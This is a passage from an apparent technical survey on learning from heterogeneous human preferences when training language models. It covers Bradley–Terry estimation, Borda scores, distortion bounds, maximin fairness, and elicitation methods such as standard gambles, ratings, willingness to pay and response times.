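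Standings also depend on which options exist. Adding d lowers the probability of response a from 50 to 44 per cent in the policy with the highest minimum standing, because d gives user 1 many more bad policies to rank below the chosen one. Adding a second response that both users value exactly as they value b means that a larger share of all policies suits user 2, so user 2 needs a higher utility to reach the same standing. The policy with the highest minimum standing then gives response a only about 36 per cent of the time. A language model can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways, so the result could depend on how many paraphrases each answer has.

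Alamdari and colleagues write that their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. A more basic obstacle for text is that almost all randomly chosen policies would produce gibberish. Every user would therefore rank any competent assistant above nearly all policies, and the standings would hardly distinguish one assistant from another. The designer could count only policies that someone might seriously deploy, but whoever chose those policies would then affect everyone's standing.

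## Estimating utilities from pairwise comparisons

So far we have assumed that the designer knows every user's cardinal utilities. Usually the designer has only a list of choices between two responses. What the designer can learn from the list depends on whether it records who made each choice. The best case is a single known person who makes a great many choices.

### One person, many comparisons

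Suppose the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes this person's choices. If person $i$ picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $p$, the model implies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_i\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')].$$

The designer can estimate the left-hand side, the log-odds, by counting choices. User 1 from the running example has utilities of 1, 0 and 0.4 for a, b and c. If $\beta_1=2$, this user picks a over b 88 per cent of the time and c over b 69 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 0.8, so the utility of c lies 40 per cent of the way from that of b to that of a. If the model is right, the designer can therefore get from the user's mistakes the kind of information that otherwise requires questions about lotteries.

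But the log-odds depend only on the product of choice consistency and the utility gap. A gap of 1 with a consistency of 1 and a gap of 2 with a consistency of 0.5 both give a choice rate of 73 per cent, so no number of answers from the person is enough to tell them apart.

With two or more people, ignoring differences in consistency can distort the maximin policy. Suppose user 1 has a consistency of 1 and user 2 has a consistency of 0.5, but the designer assumes that both have 1, as standard training does. With each user's worst response set to zero, user 2's fitted utilities are half their true size. Like the arbitrary rescaling described earlier, this changes the maximin policy, which gives b two thirds of the time instead of half. Range normalisation would cancel the consistency factor, but it would also ignore how much each user has at stake.

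Comparisons also contain no information about levels, since adding a constant to all of a person's utilities leaves every gap unchanged. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, user 1 prefers a to b by 0.5, and user 2 prefers b to a by 0.5. The designer knows both gaps exactly. These two cases fit the data equally well:

| | User 1: a, b | User 2: a, b | Maximin policy | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
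| User 1 is badly off | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 | Always a | 0.5 |
| User 2 is badly off | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | Always b | 0.5 |

An even mix guarantees only 0.25, and any other policy does worse in one of the cases. So even with perfect data about both users, the worst-off user can end up with half of what was possible.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. It considers rules that combine the rewards different types of user get from a response into one score. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, rank responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the data. The minimum and Nash welfare both fail this test. But the model assumes that every type is equally consistent in its choices. If consistency varies in unknown ways, the average fails too, because the weights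 in the sum are unknown.

The result covers only rules that score a response by its own rewards. It does not exclude regret, which also uses the reward from the person's best response, so the unknown constant cancels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead avoids the constant by measuring each person's welfare as the gain over tossing a coin between the two options in every choice the model will face. Maximin over these gains is a special case of the paper's method for limiting harm to individuals. It never leaves anyone with a negative gain, because the model could always toss the coin. But someone whose choices are close to random seems to gain almost nothing from any policy, so maximin over these gains tends to count inconsistent choosers among the worst off.

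### A spelling mistake and a medical error

Whitfill and Slocum objected that people reject a spelling mistake almost as reliably as dangerous medical advice. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the utility gap between two responses is the log-odds that one beats the other. A win rate of 99 per cent gives a gap of 4.6, and a win rate of 99.9 per cent gives a gap of 6.9, which is half as large again. In 100 comparisons, however, a response with a 99.9 per cent win rate has a 90 per cent chance of winning every time, and one with a 99 per cent win rate has a 37 per cent chance. If either response wins every time, its best-fitting utility gap is infinite.

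A designer can get around this by measuring a large gap in steps. If A beats B 88 per cent of the time and B beats C 88 per cent of the time, the model puts A 4 points above C without anyone having to estimate a 98 per cent win rate directly. The estimated gap then depends on the exact shape of the curve. If one improvement wins 73 per cent of the time and another wins 99 per cent, the second is 4.6 times as large on the logistic curve, but 3.8 times as large if people's errors follow a normal distribution.

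Intermediate steps do not answer the deeper part of the objection. People reliably reject misspelled text because the mistake is easy to see, but they may miss a wrong dose because they aren't doctors. In the model, consistency then varies between prompts as well as between people. The fitted utilities measure how noticeable a difference is, much as counting just noticeable differences would, and a designer who used them would put spelling ahead of correct doses.

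Few people answer enough questions for designers to estimate their utility for each response separately, so designers assume that utility depends on features of the response. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) analyse the case where a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. The designer can work out a person's weights if the designer knows that person's choice rate for each comparison and the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are features. Modern feature lists are long; Aouad and colleagues, for instance, took 2,880 features from the last layer of a language model. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that estimating weights this way needs an unrealistically rich set of answers from each user.

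### What an even split can hide

Most datasets pool comparisons from many people, with few from each, so very different populations can produce the same win rate, as in the earlier example where 70 per cent of labels favoured one response. If responses a and b each win half the time, all users may be indifferent, or half may get a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b while the other half get the reverse. In the second case, always giving a leaves half the users with a utility of 0.

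*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a third possibility, in which people always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference. Half of them get about 1/2 from each option and barely prefer *a*, while the rest get 0 from *a* and 1 from *b*. The average utility is 1/4 under *a* and 3/4 under *b*, so choosing *a* gives only a third of the average utility available. For the worst off, the ratio is infinite, because the lowest utility is 0 under *a* and about 1/2 under *b*.

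An even mix of a and b gives everyone about 1/2 in the last two cases. A designer who cares about the worst off and knows only that preferences are evenly split should toss a coin to choose between a and b.

### The score behind a single reward

Halpern and colleagues explain how the single reward function in standard training ranks responses. For a given prompt, let $D$ be the distribution from which the designer draws responses for comparison. The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a random draw from $D$, in the eyes of a random annotator:

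$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\Pr(y \text{ beats } z)\big].$$

With unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response, the best fit satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=B(y)$$

for every $y$. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward function predicts. If it were below the true rate, raising $r(y)$ would improve the fit, and if it were above, lowering $r(y)$ would. The predicted rate rises with $r(y)$ along the same curve for every response, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo already had the equation, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

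With two options, the Borda score is a majority vote. In the opening example, the larger group prefers assistant A by 2 points and the smaller group prefers B by 4. If the larger group makes up 80 per cent of users and everyone has a consistency of 1, A wins 71 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though maximin picks B.

With more options, Borda scores often favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who want summaries. The first type gets a utility of 4 from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. The second gets 0, 1 and 4, respectively. The third gets 1 from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score. Shirali and colleagues call this a promotion of mediocrity. A maximin designer would also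 choose medium summaries, because the third type gets nothing from the others. Critics of standard training often judge it by average utility, and some of their objections no longer apply when it is judged by the utility of the worst-off person.

The dependence on $D$ is harder to excuse. In another of their examples, two equally common types get these rewards from three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
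|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Suppose the designer draws responses 1 and 2 equally often. If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of draws, response 2 has a higher Borda score than response 1. At 4 per cent, response 1 has the higher score. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the maximin policy is still to give response 1 about 73 per cent of the time and response 2 otherwise. The researchers also estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. A different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking of the answers for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136.

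### How much average utility pooled data can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility is lost by learning only from comparisons. The paper assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response to one prompt. Each user makes a fixed number of comparisons, following a Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency β for everyone. The number of users grows without limit, so sampling error disappears. A training method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

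If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For large β this is about β/2. At β = 4.6, a user picks the best possible response over the worst 99 per cent of the time, and the bound is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which every response beats every other half the time. Suppose β = 4.6 and 1 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from a special response and 0 from everything else, while the other 99 per cent get 0 from the special response and 0.0043 from everything else. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones. The special response has an average utility of 0.01, about 2.3 times that of any other, but the designer can't tell from the comparisons which one it is.

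The balance is possible because the logistic curve flattens. At this consistency, a small utility gap moves the choice rate by about 1.15 per unit of utility, while the largest possible gap, 1, moves it by only 0.49. The bound is the ratio of these two numbers. The flattening also makes the problem worse for more consistent users, because when people almost always choose what they prefer, the choice rate shows little about how much they prefer it. At β = 1 the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range and the bound is only 1.08, whereas at β = 10 it is 5.

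Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It uses no reward model and instead looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. These include the policy with the highest average utility, which limits how far the chosen policy's average utility can fall below the highest. The guarantee holds for any reference policy, any limit on moving away from it, and any way of choosing which pairs to compare.

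Standard training does worse. With no limit on moving away from the reference policy, its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6, and for large β it is at least about β. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. For example, suppose nearly all comparisons involve response c, which most users love. Most users also slightly prefer a to b, but a tiny minority loves b. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference policy almost never gives c and the limit keeps the trained policy close to it, training effectively chooses between a and b, and it picks b. If the designer correlates the draws of the two responses in a pair, the distortion is unbounded. Gölz and colleagues leave open how standard training performs when the pairs come from the reference policy.

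### Bounds for the worst off

All these bounds concern average utility, so a policy can meet them and still give some users no utility. Gölz and colleagues list fairness as an open question. A small change to their example establishes the worst case for minimum utility.

Suppose there are four responses and β = 1. Five per cent of users get utility 1 from one special response and 0 from the other three. Everyone else gets about 0.95 from the special response and 1 from each of the others. Every comparison again splits evenly, so a designer can't tell from them which response is special. Always giving the special response would guarantee everyone about 0.95. But the designer must give at least one response no more than a quarter of the time, and if that response is the special one, the minority's expected utility is at most 0.25.

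With $m$ responses, the loss approaches a factor of $m$ as the minority shrinks, whatever the value of β. A designer can limit the loss to a factor of $m$ without any data by giving every response equally often, which guarantees each person at least $1/m$ of their best utility. In the worst case, therefore, one anonymous comparison per user does not improve what the designer can guarantee the worst off. This result does not apply to average utility, because a tiny minority hardly affects the average.

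Real populations are rarely so finely balanced, and objectives less strict than the minimum have better bounds. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) studies rankings of two options and finds a voting rule that loses at most a factor of √2 in the geometric mean of people's utilities. The corresponding factor for the minimum is 2.

Group labels help much more. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives a training method under which every named group gets at least $1/D(\beta)$ of the average utility that the best single policy for that group would provide, once the group has supplied enough comparisons. Since no shared policy can give a group more than that group's own best policy would, the method's lowest group average is also at least $1/D(\beta)$ of the highest minimum group average that any shared policy could reach. The method adapts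 its responses to a user's groups, so the assistant has to know which groups the user belongs to. The guarantee still covers only the average within each group.

The paper tests the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups. For each group, it divides the average rating under the group's best permitted mix of coffees by the average under the trained policy. It then reports the largest ratio, which shows how far the worst-served group falls short of its best mix. The new method scored 1.08. Nash learning on the whole population scored 1.28, which was worse than the 1.12 from ignoring preferences and serving all four coffees equally often. In a second test, which used a language model's ratings of six answers to a science question, the new method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36. An even mix did worse, at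 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average from anonymous data by adding an assumption about the population. They start from a flaw in standard training. When the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are a weighted average of individual users' weights. Each user counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, averaged over comparisons, where $p$ is the rate at which the user chooses one response over the other. A user who splits 50–50 has a factor of 0.25, and one who splits 98–2 has a factor of 0.02. Training therefore gives the least influence to the users with the firmest preferences, who may have the most to lose.

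The sign estimator uses only which response wins the majority of comparisons, not the margin. It replaces the usual penalty with one that counts wrongly predicted choices. Its key assumption is that individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average. Under this assumption, two responses with the same average utility each win half of their comparisons, and otherwise the response with the higher average utility wins the majority.

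To test this, the researchers built 200 simulated people from long survey interviews and asked a language model how likely each was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees, and reduced disagreements with the true average preference from about 12 to 8 per cent. It also beat a method that sorts users into two, three or five clusters. In a later version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues also report better predictions on real human feedback.

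The estimator cannot support a maximin objective because it recovers the order of average utilities but not their size, and gives no information about how individuals differ from the average. The symmetry assumption also fails when a minority has unusually strong preferences. In the paper's motivating example, 70 per cent of users prefer one option by 1 point and 30 per cent prefer the other by a huge margin. Standard training picks the majority's option, even though its average utility is much lower. That option wins just over 51 per cent of comparisons, so the sign estimator picks it as well.

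### Knowing that two answers came from one person

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. They then examine how a little information about annotators would help. The smallest amount they consider is knowing that two labels came from the same person, without knowing who.

This is enough to tell apart the main explanations of an even split. If everyone is indifferent and answers the same question twice, the two answers agree half the time. If there are two camps, with a utility gap of 4 between the responses and a consistency of 1, the two answers agree 96 per cent of the time. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of different questions can predict how often the answers would agree. Shirali and colleagues use this prediction to estimate how much preferences vary between people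 and to correct the DPO training objective. The correction brings the policy closer to the one that is best for average utility. A designer using it for maximin would learn that a response divides people, but not how badly off the losing side is.

At the other extreme, one annotator of every type labels each comparison. There is then a neat way to find the average. Keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. Since the types choose independently,

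$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all pick } y)}{\Pr(\text{all pick } y')}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\,[r_u(y)-r_u(y')]\Big),$$

so the odds of unanimity depend only on the sum of the types' reward differences. The cost is that the designer throws away every disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable with more than three types, for any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the best one for the average.

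The trick does not help a maximin designer, because two types with reward differences of 3 and −1 produce the same odds of unanimity as two types with differences of 1 and 1, even though one type in the first pair loses from the change. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type, which suits maximin much better. This uses all the data and keeps the types separate, but it takes more training and storage, and the designer needs to know each annotator's type.

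### Choosing from three

Chidambaram and colleagues show that a designer cannot discover hidden, unlabelled user types if each user compares only one pair of responses, even with infinitely many users. For example, if half the population has some set of feature weights and the other half has the same weights with every sign reversed, the population splits evenly on every comparison, whatever the weights are.

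The answer changes if each user picks a favourite from three responses. Suppose half of all users want long summaries and half want short ones, and each step in length is worth the same amount to them:

| Population | Any comparison of two | Share choosing medium from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50–50 | 33% |
| Two camps, each step worth 1 | 50–50 | 24% |
| Two camps, each step worth 2 | 50–50 | 12% |

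People choose a medium summary only if they prefer it to both extremes, and few people in a divided population do. The share who choose it therefore shows both that the population is divided and how strongly each side holds its preference.

The general theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. One choice from three or more options per user is enough to determine the whole distribution of feature weights in the population, under these conditions:

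- Reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options.
- Very large weights are rare enough. Most common distributions qualify.
- The features of the options vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The options a user sees do not depend on that user's preferences.

The last condition can easily fail when people write their own prompts, because what they ask about reflects what they care about. The theorem also fixes every user's choice consistency at 1, so a type that cares little is still indistinguishable from one that chooses carelessly.

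The result is consistent with the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues. When users give several comparisons, that bound applies only to methods, such as standard training and Nash learning, that rarely choose a response that loses to every other in a majority vote. To benefit from richer answers, a method must sometimes be willing to choose such a response because a minority values it very highly.

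To find the types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO, which combines DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. The designer picks a number of types and starts with one copy of the model for each. The procedure estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well each model predicts that annotator's choices. It then retrains each model with the annotators weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. For example, suppose two types are equally common and an annotator has made three choices. If one model gave each choice a probability of 0.7 and the other gave each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.84.

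One experiment simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and recorded a single choice per user. For the two opposites, the best model predicted preferences with 52 and 55 per cent accuracy when trained on choices between two phrases, and 58 per cent each when trained on choices among three. With true personality labels and more data, accuracy was 76 and 77 per cent. Most of the gap remained even with a third phrase, so a proof that the types are identifiable in principle gives little assurance that training will find them. The procedure can also stop at a poor solution, depending on where it starts.

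The last step combines the models into one policy that minimises the largest regret among the types. It uses the weights game, with regrets in place of utilities. In a test with simulated annotators from four countries, based on opinion polls, the largest regret was 1.73, against 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the models at random. In the personality test, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26 respectively. The researchers calculated these regrets from the rewards that their trained models imply, so any error in finding the types also affects the reported regrets.

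Regret suits comparison data better than minimum utility does, but it still needs a common unit across types, and here that unit depends on how consistently each type chooses. If one type chooses half as consistently as another, its fitted regrets are half as large for the same real loss, so the policy protects it less.

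## Asking people how strongly they prefer

When people choose between two responses, the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one is how consistently they choose it. A designer could instead ask them directly how strong their preference is, or look for other signs of it. The table shows four methods applied to user 1 from the running example, whose utilities for responses a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0.4.

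| Method | User 1's answer | What makes it cardinal | What comparing people requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Indifferent between c for sure and a 40% chance of a, otherwise b | The user values lotteries at their expected utility | A best and worst outcome that mean the same for everyone |
| Rating scale | 10 for a, 0 for b, 4 for c | Equal steps on the scale are equal steps in utility | Everyone uses the scale in the same way |
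| Willingness to pay | £10 to get a instead of b, £4 to get c instead of b | Every pound is worth the same to this user | A pound is worth the same to all users, and each user has a zero point |
| Response time | Picks a over b faster than c over b | Faster choices mean larger utility differences | Some other source of information |

### The standard gamble

The standard gamble, the method used to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, finds the odds that make someone indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble. Health economists use it to value health states. For example, a respondent chooses between 20 years with chronic pain and a gamble that gives 20 years of full health with probability $p$ and immediate death otherwise. If the respondent is indifferent at $p=0.9$ and values lotteries at their expected utility, living with the pain has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where death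 is 0 and full health is 1.

People's answers depart from expected utility in systematic ways. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes two that matter here. People give losses from some reference point more weight than equal gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, correct for both with the formula

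$$u=\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+k\,w^-(1-p)},$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the weights a person gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and $k$ is how many times as heavily a loss counts as an equal gain. If user 1 treats c as the reference point, the gamble offers a gain of $1-u$ or a loss of $u$. The formula finds the $u$ at which the weighted gain and loss balance.

Suppose both users judge probabilities correctly but count losses twice as heavily as gains. If the corrected utility of c is 0.4, they will be indifferent between c and the gamble when the chance of their best response is 57 per cent. A designer who takes this answer at face value will set the utility of c at 0.57 and always give c, while one who corrects it will set the utility at 0.4 and choose the even mix of a and b.

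It is not obvious which designer is right. If we offered the two users c or a coin toss between a and b, both would pick c, so the correction overrules their own choice. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, warn that it is bold to claim to know people's preferences better than they report them. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes expected utility itself as a summary of psychological effects, such as the attraction of better outcomes and the dislike of risk, and prospect theory as adding two more. On that account, anyone who calls only the added effects errors needs to justify the distinction.

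There is such an argument for loss aversion. If the same users took their worst response as the starting point, the gamble would contain no losses and they would be indifferent at 40 per cent. Their answers therefore depend on how the options are described, which makes them a poor measure of how well an assistant serves each user.

Misjudged probabilities matter most when the stakes are very unequal. A common formula for probability weights, which *Unbiased assessment of disease surveillance utilities* takes from the psychologist Drazen Prelec, is

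$$w(p)=\exp\{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.65$, a 1 per cent chance counts as about 7 per cent and a 99 per cent chance as about 95 per cent, while chances near 37 per cent hardly change. Suppose a user values correcting a medical error ten times as much as correcting a spelling mistake. Under expected utility, the user would be indifferent between the spelling correction for sure and a 10 per cent chance of the medical one. With these weights, the user is indifferent when the chance is only 2.7 per cent, so a designer who assumes expected utility wrongly concludes that the medical correction is worth 37 times as much.

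Lipman and colleagues tested their correction on 99 students, who valued three health states using both standard gambles and time trade-offs. A time trade-off asks how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years in the impaired state, so it does not involve probabilities. Standard gambles usually give higher values. The researchers measured each student's loss aversion, probability weights and attitude to length of life. After they corrected for these, the two methods no longer differed significantly. This is encouraging, but two methods can agree and still share an error, and the correction assumes that people take the impaired state as their reference point.

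The sessions lasted about 55 minutes, which is a long time for three outcomes when an assistant has an enormous number of possible replies. A designer could save some effort by adapting the time trade-off, for example by asking user 1 how many of 100 prompts would have to get a, with the rest getting b, to be as good as all of them getting c. An answer of 40 gives the same utility without mentioning chance, as long as the value of replies adds up across prompts.

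Neither question makes different people's utilities comparable. Health economists set death to 0 and full health to 1 for everyone, and these outcomes have a similar meaning for most people. An assistant's users have no such common outcomes. If the designer instead sets each user's own worst response to 0 and best response to 1, this is range normalisation, which has the faults already described.

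### Ratings

Ratings are quicker to collect than choices over gambles or payments. They also appear to measure how well off someone is, whereas gambles and payments measure only differences. A maximin designer needs to know how well off each person is, but using ratings for this requires two strong assumptions.

Ratings can serve as cardinal utilities only if equal steps on the scale are equal steps in utility. Cooper and colleagues examine this assumption for life satisfaction, which official surveys measure from 0 to 10 and researchers routinely average. Defenders of averaging argue that people asked to use a linear scale treat a move from 3 to 4 as equal to a move from 8 to 9. Cooper and colleagues reply that people may see two steps as the same size without caring about them equally.

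In a UK study, 300 people answered standard gamble questions, choosing between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing which position they would occupy. Their choices showed an aversion to inequality that was unrelated to their politics. In an earlier study using time trade-offs, Peasgood and colleagues also found that steps near the bottom of the life satisfaction scale were worth somewhat more than steps near the top.

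How ratings convert to utility can change who counts as worst off. Suppose user 1 rates half the assistant's replies 10 and half 0, while user 2 rates every reply 4. The average ratings are 5 and 4, so user 2 appears worse off. But if utility rises with the square root of the rating, then on a scale from 0 to 1, user 1 averages 0.5 and user 2 averages 0.63, so user 1 is worse off.

People must also use the scale the same way. To check this, Cooper and colleagues had participants rate the lives of fictional characters. They randomized whether people did this before or after the gambles, in case one task influenced the other.

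A designer could put users' ratings on a common scale by asking them to rate the same two descriptions of how an assistant serves someone, one good and one bad. If user 1 rates them 8 and 3 while user 2 rates them 6 and 1, user 2's ratings are two points lower, so a 5 from user 2 corresponds to a 7 from user 1. This adjustment assumes that the users agree on how good each case is and differ only in how they use numbers. If user 2 gives low ratings because bad service really does more harm to people in user 2's situation, the adjustment hides that additional harm.

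### Asking for only a few numbers

Economists often avoid numerical questions because people find them hard. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, show that a few can go a long way. They start with everyone's complete ranking of $m$ options and then ask each person for the numerical value of their top $q$ options. Choosing the option with the highest total of revealed values guarantees a distortion of at most

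$$1+\frac{m-1}{q}$$

for the sum of utilities. With 100 options, that is 100 for one number per person and 10.9 for ten. These values must already be on a common scale, but they need not be exact. If every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, the guarantees become worse only by a constant factor.

Knowing people's favourites helps a maximin designer less, because the worst-off person may be getting a response far down their list. Amanatidis and colleagues' better method searches the whole ranking. It can use questions such as "Is this option at least half as good as your favourite?" For 1,024 ranked responses, ten such questions find the lowest-ranked one that is at least half as good as the favourite. Repeating the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on down to 1/1,024 brings the total to about 100 questions. The designer then knows the value of each response relative to the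 favourite to within a factor of two, except for responses worth less than 1/1,024 as much as the favourite.

However, calling one option "half as good" as another makes sense only if utility has a real zero, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility doesn't have one. The designer would have to choose a zero, such as getting no reply at all, and would still have to compare the value of one person's favourite with that of another's.

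*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* needs fewer questions because it makes a stronger assumption, that utility is a weighted sum of a policy's overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. Participants compare these results for two allocation policies and may answer that the two are equal. If someone considers two points of one result worth the same as one point of another, the second has twice the weight.

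About 40 questions per person were enough to estimate the weights. Language models given people's written explanations did not predict their answers any better. An assistant's users could compare summaries of its performance in the same way, although a few figures may leave out what matters most to a particular user. The method sets the overall size of each person's weights by a rule, so it does not measure whether one person cares more than another.

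### Willingness to pay

Because comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking about money instead. Labellers choose the better of two responses and state the most they would happily spend to get it. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. The stated amount $m$ replaces the win or loss in training, which fits the reward function $r$ by minimising

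$$\sum\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-m\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response. The reward difference between two responses then estimates the price of moving from one to the other, so an improvement worth 5 counts as much as five improvements worth 1.

The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, who reported that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. One labeller valued a full answer to a question about data structures at 6.34 more than a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error. In another example, the more formal of two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family was valued at 0.13 more than the other. For some of the data, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

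A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests that the amounts contain information a model can learn. But only the first model was trained to predict amounts, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in scale.

The downstream tests are more informative. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with their cardinal version, and measured how often each favoured the response the labeller preferred:

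| Measure | Choices only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal version does better where more is at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But several of these figures are close to or below 50 per cent, and they depend heavily on the penalty for leaving the reference model. With a penalty ten times weaker, the cardinal version favoured the preferred response 65 per cent of the time and the ordinal version 50 per cent. With a penalty 2.5 times stronger, both scored 34 per cent.

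In a separate test with simulated preferences, the cardinal version achieved about 50 per cent more reward. The labels in that test were exact reward differences, so the result shows how useful perfect answers would be rather than the answers people actually give.

Respondents only stated what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments are not very different, but those experiments mostly concern goods people might buy, and few people have ever paid for a better version of a single paragraph.

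### What a pound is worth

Pounds provide a common unit only if a pound is worth the same to everyone, which is unlikely when some users are rich and others poor.

Suppose user 1 is rich and would pay £4 for an improvement worth one unit of utility, while user 2 is poor and would pay £1. If we value each user's worst response at £0, responses a, b and c are worth £4, £0 and £1.60 to user 1, and £0, £1 and £0.40 to user 2. The table shows how often each objective chooses a, which is user 1's favourite.

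| Objective | True utilities | Pounds | Pounds divided by each user's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | a and b tie | 100% | a and b tie |
| Highest minimum | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Smallest largest regret | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Wealth has the same effect as the arbitrary rescaling described earlier. It favours user 1 under a sum or regret objective but counts against user 1 under maximin, because large payments make someone look well served.

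A designer cannot tell from stated amounts alone whether someone has no money to spare or little at stake. Maximin would therefore give the same advantage to poor users and to rich users who hardly care what the assistant does, because both would pay very little for any reply and look badly served under every policy. A designer might welcome a bias towards the poor, who are often worse off in other ways, but that reason does not apply to the rich users.

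Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This cancels the difference in wealth, as the last column shows, but it also cancels any real difference in how much the users care. If both users were equally rich and user 1 cared four times as much, the amounts in pounds would be the same, both before and after dividing. Whitfill and Slocum justify the step by noting that multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, but that holds only for one person's preferences.

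The division can cause trouble even when the aim is to learn a single preference, as theirs is. In the training data, only one labeller judged each comparison. Suppose one labeller received mostly medical questions and another mostly spelling mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation would make a typical medical error count about as much as a typical spelling mistake, which asking about money was meant to prevent. Assigning comparisons at random makes this unlikely when each labeller answers thousands, but not when each user answers ten.

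### Response time and agreement

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times might show how strong a preference is without further questions. But response times also vary because some people are slower than others and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by one annotator, and uses only the order of the times.

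In each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom. It scores each comparison by the predicted utility difference $s$ between the chosen response and the rejected one. Training then makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in turn, picking each remaining item $j$ with probability

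$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where the sum covers the items still without a place. The artificial item penalises a negative $s$, which would mean that the model preferred the rejected response. With one comparison per group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

Suppose someone makes one choice quickly and another slowly. A model that predicts differences of 2 for the quick choice and 0.5 for the slow one gives the observed ranking a probability of 0.46. A model with the two differences swapped gives it a probability of 0.14. Both models would score equally under Bradley–Terry training, because they give the two choices the same overall probability.

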